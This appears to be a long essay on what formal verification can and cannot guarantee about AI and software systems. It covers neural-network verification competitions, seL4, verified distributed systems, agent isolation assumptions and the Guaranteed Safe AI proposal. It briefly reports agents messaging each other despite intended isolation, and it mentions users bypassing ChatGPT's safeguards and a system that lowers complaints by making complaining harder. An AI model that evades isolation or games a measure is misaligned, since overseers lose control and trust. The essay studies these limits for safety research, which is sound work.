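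| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the α,β-CROWN team, which designed their problems, left out those that a simple method could easily solve. Transformers are also harder to bound than simpler networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operation. The competition versions have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

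Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) again list VGG16 as the largest network in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The language models in current agents are typically transformers with billions of parameters, well beyond this scale.

Making a network provably robust also tends to make it less accurate. For a new set of problems in 2026, one of the competition's organisers trained networks so that tools could verify them. One of these networks classifies 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range never leads to a wrong answer. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classifies only 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove robustness to those changes for 35.5%. More time may have produced more proofs, since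 the tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 6.6% of the pictures for the first network and 1.3% for the second.

### How reliable is the verdict "verified"?

In Lean, a small kernel checks every proof. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require tools to produce a proof that another program could check, although Kaulen and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. The organisers can confirm a refutation by running the network on the input the tool found. If a tool reports that a claim is true, they can usually only check whether another tool refutes it. To discourage mistakes, the rules give 10 points for a correct answer and take away 150 for a wrong one.

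SoundnessBench tests verification tools on problems with known answers. In the 2025 version, the designers hid a counterexample in each of 50 problems, so every claim was false. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools reported 18 and 12 of the claims as verified. The team behind α,β-CROWN also designed the benchmark, which makes the tool's perfect score less impressive, but the other tools' mistakes still show that a "verified" result can be wrong.

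Language models now also write such tools. The tool that placed second in 2026, vibecheck, was built over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. Its ranking suggests that it usually gives right answers. But without proofs to check, anyone who relies on its verdicts is trusting a large program written by a language model.

Many tools also reason about exact real numbers, while a running network rounds its results. In 2025, the organisers found inputs that violated a claim on one computer but not on another. Accepting near misses as counterexamples would not solve this, because one tool could then prove a claim while another correctly "refuted" a slightly stricter one. Since 2026, the organisers have required counterexamples to lie exactly within the region. If the output violates the claim only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result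 doesn't count against tools that proved the claim. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because even their reference computer rounds. So a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the running network when an output is very close to the limit.

### Regions that stand for pedestrians and requests

A verified region is also a poor substitute for the inputs people care about. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures that show a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. Small changes to a known photograph are easy to specify, but they leave out most of what happens on a road. If a pedestrian in a dark coat stands before a white wall and moves sideways by one pixel, pixels at the edge of the coat change from white to dark, by as much as 255/255, whereas the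 region might allow a change of only 2/255. The proof would cover a slightly noisy copy of the photograph but not a photograph of the same pedestrian a moment later.

Some benchmarks use regions with a clearer physical meaning. MetaRoom concerns robots that recognise objects indoors while their camera moves. Its region contains every picture in which each pixel stays between the lowest and highest values it takes during the movement. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Because each pixel can vary independently, the region also includes pictures that no camera position would produce, and a tool may refute the claim with one of these.

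Another way to describe realistic inputs is to generate them with a second neural network. One benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera pictures. Its designers put an image generator in front of the steering network, so that the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, the angle of its heading, and two that represent variations in the surroundings. A tool can then prove something about every position of the aircraft within a range, which would be very hard to express in pixels. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems, proving 59 claims and refuting one. But these proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a wet taxiway at night if it never produces one. The assumption that the generator's pictures resemble real ones is easy to overlook because it is now part of the network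 under test.

Designers can replace the physics in the same way. A benchmark about the stability of a small drone represents the drone's movements with a network trained to approximate them. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 claims and refuted the other 12. Applying these results to a real drone would require evidence that the approximation is close enough, or a monitor like the one for the car's brakes.

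The safeNLP benchmark shows the same difficulty with language. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether a chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical questions, to which a chatbot might give harmful advice. The designers construct a region in four steps:

1. They take a sentence that the classifier should recognise, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. They produce variations of it by changing letters or words, or by having a language model rephrase it.
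3. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variation into a list of numbers, and the benchmark uses 30 numbers for each sentence.
4. They take the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains all the variations.

The claim checked for each box is that a small classifier recognises every point in it. α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and refuted it for the other 647. A refutation doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier fails on a real sentence, because the point α,β-CROWN found may not correspond to one. A proof doesn't apply to sentences outside the box, which may include new ways of asking the question, such as "Is there a person typing this?" Verification covers only the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers.

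The same would apply to a filter for harmful requests. A proof could show that the filter recognises every request near some known examples. But an attacker will look for a request far from all of them, and no one has a formula for the set of harmful requests.

### Specifying the whole car instead

Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by specifying the behaviour of the entire system instead of the learned component. For a car, the requirement could be to keep a minimum distance from every object while moving. This is easy to state precisely without mentioning the network that recognises pedestrians. It is also closer to what people want, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist but stops in time has done no harm.

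Proving the requirement still needs a model of the surroundings, and a very permissive one doesn't help much. Engineers who verify a device driver can let the environment do anything the interface permits, because the interface is well defined. Seshia and colleagues expect that doing the same for traffic would produce too many false alarms to be useful. If the model allows a pedestrian to appear one metre in front of the car at any moment, only a parked or barely moving car can pass verification. A more realistic model has to limit what pedestrians do, and some real pedestrian will eventually break that limit.

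Researchers can learn such limits from data. Seshia and colleagues have built models of human drivers from driving simulator experiments. They argue that verification must account for the uncertainty in these models, and that engineers should keep updating them with new data. They also want the assumptions a car monitors to be understandable to people, so that the car can explain to its driver why it may not be able to keep its distance.

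However, a car can monitor an assumption only through its sensors. The minimum distance applies to every object, but the car can measure the distance only to objects it has detected. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, its monitor can report that every distance is large enough while the car drives towards that pedestrian.

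## What happens when an assumption is false of the running system?

A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can still have a valid safety proof, because the proof is about a model in which the car measures its distance to every obstacle. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that every proof about a program has this kind of limit. Experience since then supports his logic, but also suggests that verified code very rarely fails. Most known faults in verified systems came from false assumptions or unverified code around the proofs.

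### Fetzer's objection and the replies

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Fetzer argued that a running program is a physical process and that nobody can find out how a physical system will behave by reasoning alone. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects such as algorithms, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems, including running compilers and processors, but is not conclusive.

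By the earlier budget theorem, a session with a budget of 5 takes at most 5 actions. This follows from the definition of `taken`, but the claim that a particular server will carry out at most 5 actions is a prediction about a machine, and a faulty memory chip could make it false.

In a letter to the editor titled *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), ten researchers accused Fetzer of attacking a position that nobody held, since the technical literature carefully described the limits of proofs. They also said he had ignored work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. They called the article irresponsible and dangerous, and criticised the editors for publishing it. The editor, Peter Denning, answered that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

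Fetzer replied that he had found the position in the writings of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two founders of the field. He added that proofs about hardware did not answer his objection, because a processor is a physical thing too. He seems right, since a proof that a circuit design carries out its instructions correctly still assumes that the chip matches the design. Fetzer denied having called verification useless. His point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. In a later online exchange, he wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

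Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. To verify a program is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. No physical event could violate this vacuous specification, so the proof needs no premise about the machine. A proof does need such a premise when the specification rules out some behaviour of the machine, so Fetzer could accept the example without giving up his main point.

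The two sides ended up agreeing more than their tone suggests. Both accepted that a proof gives no absolute guarantee about a physical machine, but they still disagreed about whether verification researchers had ever claimed otherwise. The remaining practical question is how often a proof's assumptions turn out to be false.

### The seL4 kernel

The longest record comes from seL4, a small operating system kernel that its developers verified with Isabelle/HOL. The seL4 project describes a chain of proofs:

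1. The specification prevents an application from changing data, learning information or interfering with other applications' resources without permission.
2. The C code behaves exactly as the specification describes.
3. The binary code that runs on the processor behaves as the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

Not every version of seL4 has all three proofs, and the results also depend on how the system is set up. The integrity theorem, for instance, requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. The confidentiality theorem applies only between the scheduler's "security domains", so it does not cover information flow between two agent sessions in the same domain.

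seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the premises that remain. The table gives the main ones, with an example of how each could fail:

| Assumption | Possible failure | Proofs affected |
|---|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors) | An error in the code that enters or leaves the kernel | All |
| The boot code starts the kernel in the right state (about 1,200 lines) | A wrong initial state | All |
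| The hardware works as its model predicts | A cosmic ray changes a value in memory | All |
| Other devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A network card overwrites part of the kernel | All |
| The model includes every channel through which information can flow | An application learns a secret by measuring how long operations take | Confidentiality only |

The last assumption is false, as the developers acknowledge. Suppose one application fills the processor's cache only if a secret bit is 1. Another application can then work out the bit by timing its own memory reads, which are slower when the cache is full of the first application's data. The confidentiality proof does not cover such timing channels, so its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes current work on preventing timing channels and proving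 that the prevention works.

Virtual memory poses a subtler risk. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs, and the developers justify this assumption by proving certain conditions about the kernel. But Isabelle doesn't check that their list of conditions is complete, so readers have to trust that the developers left nothing out.

The project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. In the same period, people have found small defects in every unverified category, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The absence of defects in the verified code is partly a matter of definition, because a fault caused by a false hardware assumption counts against the assumption and not the code. The total number of faults matters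 more to someone who relies on the kernel, and it is small but not zero.

Independent tests of another verified program, the C compiler CompCert, had a similar result. Researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for programs that its development version would compile incorrectly. By early 2011 they could no longer find any, although they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. According to kirancodes.me, the same research did find bugs in CompCert's unverified front end.

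### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults more systematically. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and used a tool that imitates network and disk failures. They also checked whether a bug in one system, or in comparable unverified systems, occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

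| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar example was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make IronFleet's tools accept incorrect programs |
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk |
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |

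The protocols are the hardest part of such systems to get right. The researchers specifically looked for protocol errors and found none in more than eight months, whereas well-established unverified systems have had many.

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, but a call can return only part of it, and when that happened the server crashed. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data.

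One Verdi bug was in a function that came from verified code. The function was logically correct, but it called itself once for each missing entry in a log. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up their available memory and crashed another server. The proof assumed no limit on memory, so it could not rule out the crash.

The IronFleet bug in the specification column is open to dispute. The specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled exactly-once execution by changing seven lines, and the changed code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they had proved.

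The study covers only three systems and didn't look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier, so it can't show how often those fail. But it does suggest testing the code that connects the verified part to everything else first, because that code was usually only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this code and for the specifications and tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

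A team with a verified budget for its agent could test for the same kind of failure. Suppose the harness carries out an action and then saves the remaining budget to disk. If it crashes after the action but before the save, it restarts with the old budget, and repeated crashes could allow any number of actions. The theorem about `taken` would still be true, but the running system would no longer deduct every action's cost from the budget. The harness can avoid this by saving the reduced budget before it carries out the action. A crash may then waste part of the budget, but it cannot allow extra actions.

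### A verified program with a bug in its runtime

The compression program that an AI agent tested in the experiment on kirancodes.me is a more recent case, from 2026. One of its main theorems, in shortened form, is that

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte. A version that Lean's developers presented in June 2026 lets the caller choose the limit.

The theorem covers only data that the program itself has compressed, so it gives no protection against a malicious file. The file that crashed the archive reader was 156 bytes long, but its header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the reader tried to reserve that much memory. No assumption was false, since no proof covered the archive reader. The theorem would still be true if both functions returned their input unchanged, so further proofs and tests are needed to show that the program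 compresses anything.

Proofs about Lean programs depend on the assumption that Lean's runtime works correctly, and the bug in the runtime made that assumption false. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit computer, numbers start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It may then write far more data than fits in that space. The bug could have affected any program that stored data in this way.

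The compiled form of a function can also differ from its definition, as in the string function that Trail of Bits used to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had this fault. Proofs about the function applied to its definition, but users ran the compiled version.

### When state isolation failed

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because isolation between users had failed, and some users could see the titles of another user's conversations. The same bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during one nine-hour period.

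As The Hacker News (2023) reported, the bug was in redis-py, an open-source library for fetching data from a cache, a fast temporary store. Cancelled requests could leave a connection in a faulty state. In simplified form, the failure could happen as follows:

1. The server asks the cache for Ann's data.
2. Something cancels the request before the server has read the answer.
3. The server reuses the connection to ask for Ben's data.
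4. It receives the answer meant for Ann and shows it to Ben.

According to BestHub's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT User Data*, the leftover data occasionally matched the type the next request expected, so it looked valid. On 20 March, OpenAI made a change that unintentionally increased the number of cancelled requests, which made the fault more likely. A change in one part of a system can therefore expose a false assumption about another part.

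The Agent Manifesto Project bases its isolation axioms on the separation of processes, but that separation would not have prevented this failure. Two processes with separate memory can still receive each other's data from a service they share. The failure contradicts the axiom's English description but not its formula, `session_no_shared_state`, which also allows the earlier password leak.

The titles appeared on people's screens, not in the input of another language model, but an agent that reads its state from such a cache would face the same risk. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that cached data belong to the user who requested them. This check does not depend on the library working correctly, so it can catch other faults with the same effect.

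Agents may also get around their isolation themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages although their developers had meant to isolate them.

### Products that remember earlier sessions

T1 of the Agent Manifesto includes the claim that agents keep no memory across sessions. This can be false even when nothing has malfunctioned, because some products store memories on purpose. The project's own comparison of coding tools, in the April 2026 copy, lists a file called `MEMORY.md` as the persistent memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

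By October 2026, *PerMIT* described persistent memory as the feature that lets an agent become more capable and personal with continued use. It cites several designs for such memory, two of them from 2025, and reports that thousands of people had adopted Andrej Karpathy's LLM-Wiki, a shared setup for coding agents. It notes that shared memory can pass bad information between users even when there is no attacker.

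The Agent Manifesto Project could reply that a memory file is a "structure", like any other document, and that its theory allows sessions to influence each other through structures. On this reading, T1 means that an agent remembers only what somebody has written down. This is more plausible, but far fewer conclusions follow from it. Suppose an agent misreads a web page on Monday and saves the note "skip the slow tests". On Tuesday a new session reads the note and skips those tests. The first session's mistake has affected the second, even though no process shared its memory with another.

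A more useful assumption would list the permitted channels, such as "sessions influence each other only through the files in this folder". A harness could enforce much of this by starting every session in a fresh environment containing only a copy of that folder. The team could then focus on checking what enters the folder, as *PerMIT* does with its confirmation gate.

### What follows from a false assumption

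Suppose a theorem derives a conclusion C from assumptions A and B, and A is false of the running system. The theorem is still valid, and Lean will still accept it, but it gives no reason to believe that C is true of that system. C may still be true for other reasons. In the earlier example of a session limit, the operating system might fail to kill processes at their deadlines, and every session might still end because the agents happen to finish early.

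The reverse inference is more informative. If C is false of the running system, then A or B is false too, or the system differs from the formal model in some other way. So when a session runs past its deadline, the team has a short list of places to look.

Suppose the file has an axiom `isolated`, that no session reads another's private data, but session 1 has read session 2's private data. Recording this as a second axiom would make the file contradictory, so the author should instead remove `isolated` or restrict it, for instance to sessions that don't share a cache.

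The next step is to find the conclusions that relied on the false assumption, using `#print axioms` and the theorems' hypotheses. Those conclusions need a new proof or other evidence, while the rest can stay. For seL4, a newly discovered timing channel would narrow what the confidentiality theorem covers but leave the proofs of integrity and functional correctness unchanged.

In the Agent Manifesto's dependency table, 16 of the 47 propositions depend on T1, directly or indirectly. This is a reasonable list of claims to review, but it is coarse because T1 consists of three axioms, and a product's persistent memory is no reason to doubt the one about sessions ending. The table also records the project's informal reasoning, which a Lean proof may not follow.

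More seriously, the project's rules don't allow it to withdraw T1. The project treats the eight claims of its base theory as a foundation and doesn't remove any of them when it revises the rest. Yet it gives conditions that would refute most of the base axioms. If one of those conditions were met, the project would have to break its rule or keep a refuted axiom.

One fault can make several assumptions false at once. Suppose a harness stores each session's remaining budget in a shared cache. If a session with nothing left receives another session's balance of 5 units, the assumptions that sessions are isolated and that costs are charged are both false. The two assumptions are separate axioms in Lean, so the team has to know that both rely on the same cache.

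### Which assumptions can a team monitor?

An explicit assumption shows a team what to measure, as in the earlier example of ModelPlex and a car's brakes. The project's refutation conditions could serve this purpose, but several of them describe events that no single team could observe:

| Claim | The project's refutation condition | Can one team observe it? | A more practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
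| Sessions end | Processes could run indefinitely without using resources | No | Look for sessions that are still running after their deadlines |
| Sessions share no memory | Session state could leak across processes | Yes, if a leak happens | Put a random string into one session and search for it in others |
| Structures persist | Storage could lose data in a valid transition | Partly, since the transition relation is opaque | Stop the harness during a write and compare the files |
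| The same input can lead to different outputs | All language models become deterministic | No | Send the same request many times |
| Resources are finite | Computing resources become unlimited | No | Compare the total allocated with the limit |
| People can take back resources | "Not applicable" | No | Withdraw a permission and see whether the agent can still use it |

The condition for the first claim concerns the reason for the axiom, not the axiom itself. A session stuck in a loop for a year doesn't meet the condition, because it has used electricity all that time, but a team would want to know about it. The condition for finite resources has the same weakness, since a harness can allocate more than its limit even though no one has unlimited computers.

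The two isolation axioms have better conditions. Both describe a leak or a channel between sessions, and the ChatGPT fault would count as an example. Searching for a random string is one way to look for such leaks, if the test excludes files the sessions may legitimately share. Finding the string refutes the assumption, but not finding it is weaker evidence because some leaks are rare. The 2023 fault required a cancelled request at the wrong moment, so a test on a quiet system would probably have missed it. Running the test continuously, under the load real users create, would be better.

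Revoking a permission is easier to test because the team can choose when to do it. The team could revoke one during a harmless task and record how long the agent can still use it. If the agent can use it for another ten minutes, the assumption that people can stop an agent immediately is false, but a theorem that allows a ten-minute delay might still apply.

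## How much of AI safety could rest on proof?

A team that runs a harness can monitor a few assumptions about deadlines, caches and permissions. Some researchers want much more, and argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to show, by a proof or a calculated bound, that the whole system will not cause serious harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out this proposal in detail. Its co-authors include Stuart Russell and Sanjit Seshia, who had both written earlier about verifying AI.

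### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system comes with a guarantee that depends on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain these effects are.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI system meets the safety specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

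In requirements engineering terms, the world model is domain knowledge (K). The safety specification, despite its name, is a requirement (R), because it concerns effects in the world and not just the machine's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification, and to over-approximate these effects where feasible. Without a world model, one can prove that a chatbot never outputs a certain phone number, but not that nobody is harmed by following its advice.

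Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for this approach with the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Rare failures are also hard to measure. They suggest that a car that drives a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average still has about a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. The car's record may also stop being relevant if other drivers start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars.

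### Three scales of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
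| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 8: a search with a known limit on what it has left uncovered | 10: a proven bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier strong enough at level 8 or above. The earlier budget theorem reaches level 10 on this scale because a person can read its proof in a few minutes, but its specification is only at level 3. The three scales measure different things, so an excellent proof doesn't make up for a narrow specification or a poor world model.

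They also give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose the proof is perfect, but the world model has a probability of up to ε of being wrong at each step. Over n steps, the system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but less than 1% for 5,000 steps. The real system may do better, because many errors in a model are harmless. Still, a guarantee over many steps needs an extremely accurate world model, and the value of ε has to come from evidence about the world.

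### Proofs all the way down to the hardware

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a more sweeping case in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match human experts at almost any task. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarise the plan, engineers would first build simple parts, such as sensors, memory and processors, and use physics to prove that each part meets its specification and reveals any tampering. They would then combine these parts into larger systems and use the proofs about the parts to prove claims about the whole. The plan covers hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips.

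Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace neural networks with ordinary verified code where possible. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small example in which an automated tool turned what a network had learned about adding numbers into a Python program. His team then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. This worked because addition has an exact definition to check the program against. Recognising a pedestrian has no such definition, so even if the same method produced readable code for that task, we still wouldn't know what to prove about it.

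In the same talk, Tegmark proposes outlawing AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds, as countries do with medicines. The comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring proofs, since drug companies get their numbers from clinical trials.

### How much of the physical world can a proof cover?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that strong guarantees of this kind are out of reach in the near term. His first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to check that the lander's software had no internal faults, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to about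 40%.

His second example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data about a particular body. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes.

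In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that physicists already know all the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineers have precise models of fluids, materials and circuits. Other commenters doubted that anyone can derive the engineers' models from the laws. One argued that a person who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen an experiment, could not predict how water freezes under pressure. This objection matters more for verification than Omohundro's reply, because Level 4 on the world-model scale requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws, and knowing the laws isn't enough if the derivation is too long for anyone to carry out.

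Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they offer three replies. The first is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, which is sensible but may make the resulting bound too weak to be useful. The second is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The third is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them easier to confirm.

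### Which harms can anyone specify?

Even with a perfect simulation of the world, a proof that an AI system is safe would need a definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a language model's beliefs. A third option is to use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, but a system that optimises such a measure may lower it without reducing the harm, for instance by making it harder to complain.

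The problem arises even in software, where the environment is all code. A commenter on Dickson's post asked how one would specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in some database server on the internet. Each message the program sends might be harmless by itself, and only a certain sequence would cause the damage. To specify that the program harms nothing else, one would have to describe everything it could harm. It is much easier to specify that nobody can break into the program, because this concerns only the program's own behaviour.

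Supporters of verification often answer by pointing to narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues list several:

- computers that nobody can log in to without the right password;
- DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain known pathogens;
- AI chips that work only in one place or for a limited time, or that people can switch off remotely;
- sensors that erase their secret keys if somebody tampers with them.

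Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a much broader claim than this one. Proving that a synthesiser rejects every sequence on a list of dangerous ones requires no simulation of the human body. The proof could resemble the earlier theorem about a filter, which holds for any rule, but it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dickson did not invent the broader claim, since he quotes a passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues propose to bound the risk of harmful applications for any sequence. His objections are convincing against that claim but much less so against the narrower one about the list.

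In the same discussion, Omohundro said he aims to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, not to prove that an AI system always behaves safely. A critic answered that a hostile AI could avoid the protected infrastructure and build its own elsewhere. Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, likewise welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

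The outlook is less hopeful for the behaviour of advanced AI systems as a whole. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, an international research agenda from 2025, concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that mathematics makes such assurance impossible, usually citing the halting problem or Rice's theorem, which generalises it. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The earlier result about tools that might attempt a forbidden action is very similar.

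The theorem rules out algorithms that always give an answer and are right about every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program has the property, or from building a verifier that sometimes gives up. Lean's termination check, for example, rejects some functions that would terminate.

The Collatz conjecture shows how a designer can take advantage of this. It concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one, until it reaches 1. Nobody knows whether the procedure ends for every starting number, so nobody can currently prove that a program that follows it always stops. Adding a step limit makes the proof easy:

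```lean
def collatz : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0, n => n
  | steps + 1, n =>
    if n ≤ 1 then n
    else if n % 2 = 0 then collatz steps (n / 2)
    else collatz steps (3 * n + 1)
```

The function's first argument is the number of steps left. Lean accepts the definition because this number falls every time the function calls itself, but the function may run out of steps before it reaches 1. Adding a step limit so that Lean accepts the function is an example of Omohundro's point about AI safety, that people don't need to verify arbitrary software if they design their systems to be verifiable.

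Rice's theorem does matter if an agent keeps writing new tools for itself, because no harness can automatically classify every such tool as safe or unsafe. The harness can require a proof with each tool, but it will then reject safe tools whose proofs the agent couldn't find. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) notes that a verifier always needs some kind of proof to guide it, because the general problem is undecidable.

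A neural network of fixed size that receives one picture of fixed resolution has only finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm could in principle check them all. Such networks are hard to verify because there are far too many inputs to check in practice, not because of the theorem.

### Does complexity put some safe behaviour beyond proof?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims to have found a different limit, which no amount of computing power would remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. (This K is unrelated to domain knowledge.) A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, since no program much shorter than the record would print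 it.

Hasan represents an interaction with an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the output and a policy, which here means a rule for the output. P(x) means that the output complies with the rule. The argument is as follows:

1. Suppose a sound formal system T, one that proves only true statements, can prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for some string x.
2. A program could then go through all the proofs in T, one after another, until it found a proof of such a statement, and print x.
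3. This program consists of a fixed part, whose length is c bits, and the number n, which takes roughly log₂ n bits to write down.
4. So K(x) is at most about c + log₂ n. For large n this is less than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

For example, if the fixed part takes 100,000 bits and n is a million, a program of little more than 100,000 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits. T therefore cannot prove any such statement once n is large enough. This part of the argument is correct. Gregory Chaitin published it in 1974 for statements about complexity alone, and adding P(x) does not change it.

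Hasan then mistakenly concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction of high complexity. The theorem concerns proofs of P(x) and K(x) > n together, but a verifier needs to prove only P(x), not that the interaction is complex.

A simple counterexample is the rule that x must begin with 0. Half of all strings of any length comply, so the rule meets Hasan's condition that compliant strings be sufficiently common. Writing 0 as `false`, a single theorem in Lean certifies all of them:

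```lean
theorem compliant (rest : List Bool) :
    (false :: rest).head? = some false := rfl
```

The proof depends only on the first bit, however complex the rest is. Complexity doesn't prevent a proof for any other rule that a program can check either, because the verifier can run that program on x and use the record of the run as its proof. For instance, a verifier can check that a car has kept a minimum distance by comparing two numbers, however complex the picture from the car's camera is.

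For some rules, no fixed, sound verifier can prove compliance in every case where an agent complies. One example is the rule that every program an agent writes must never send a certain message, whatever happens. The cause is undecidability, as in Rice's theorem, not the complexity of the individual interaction.

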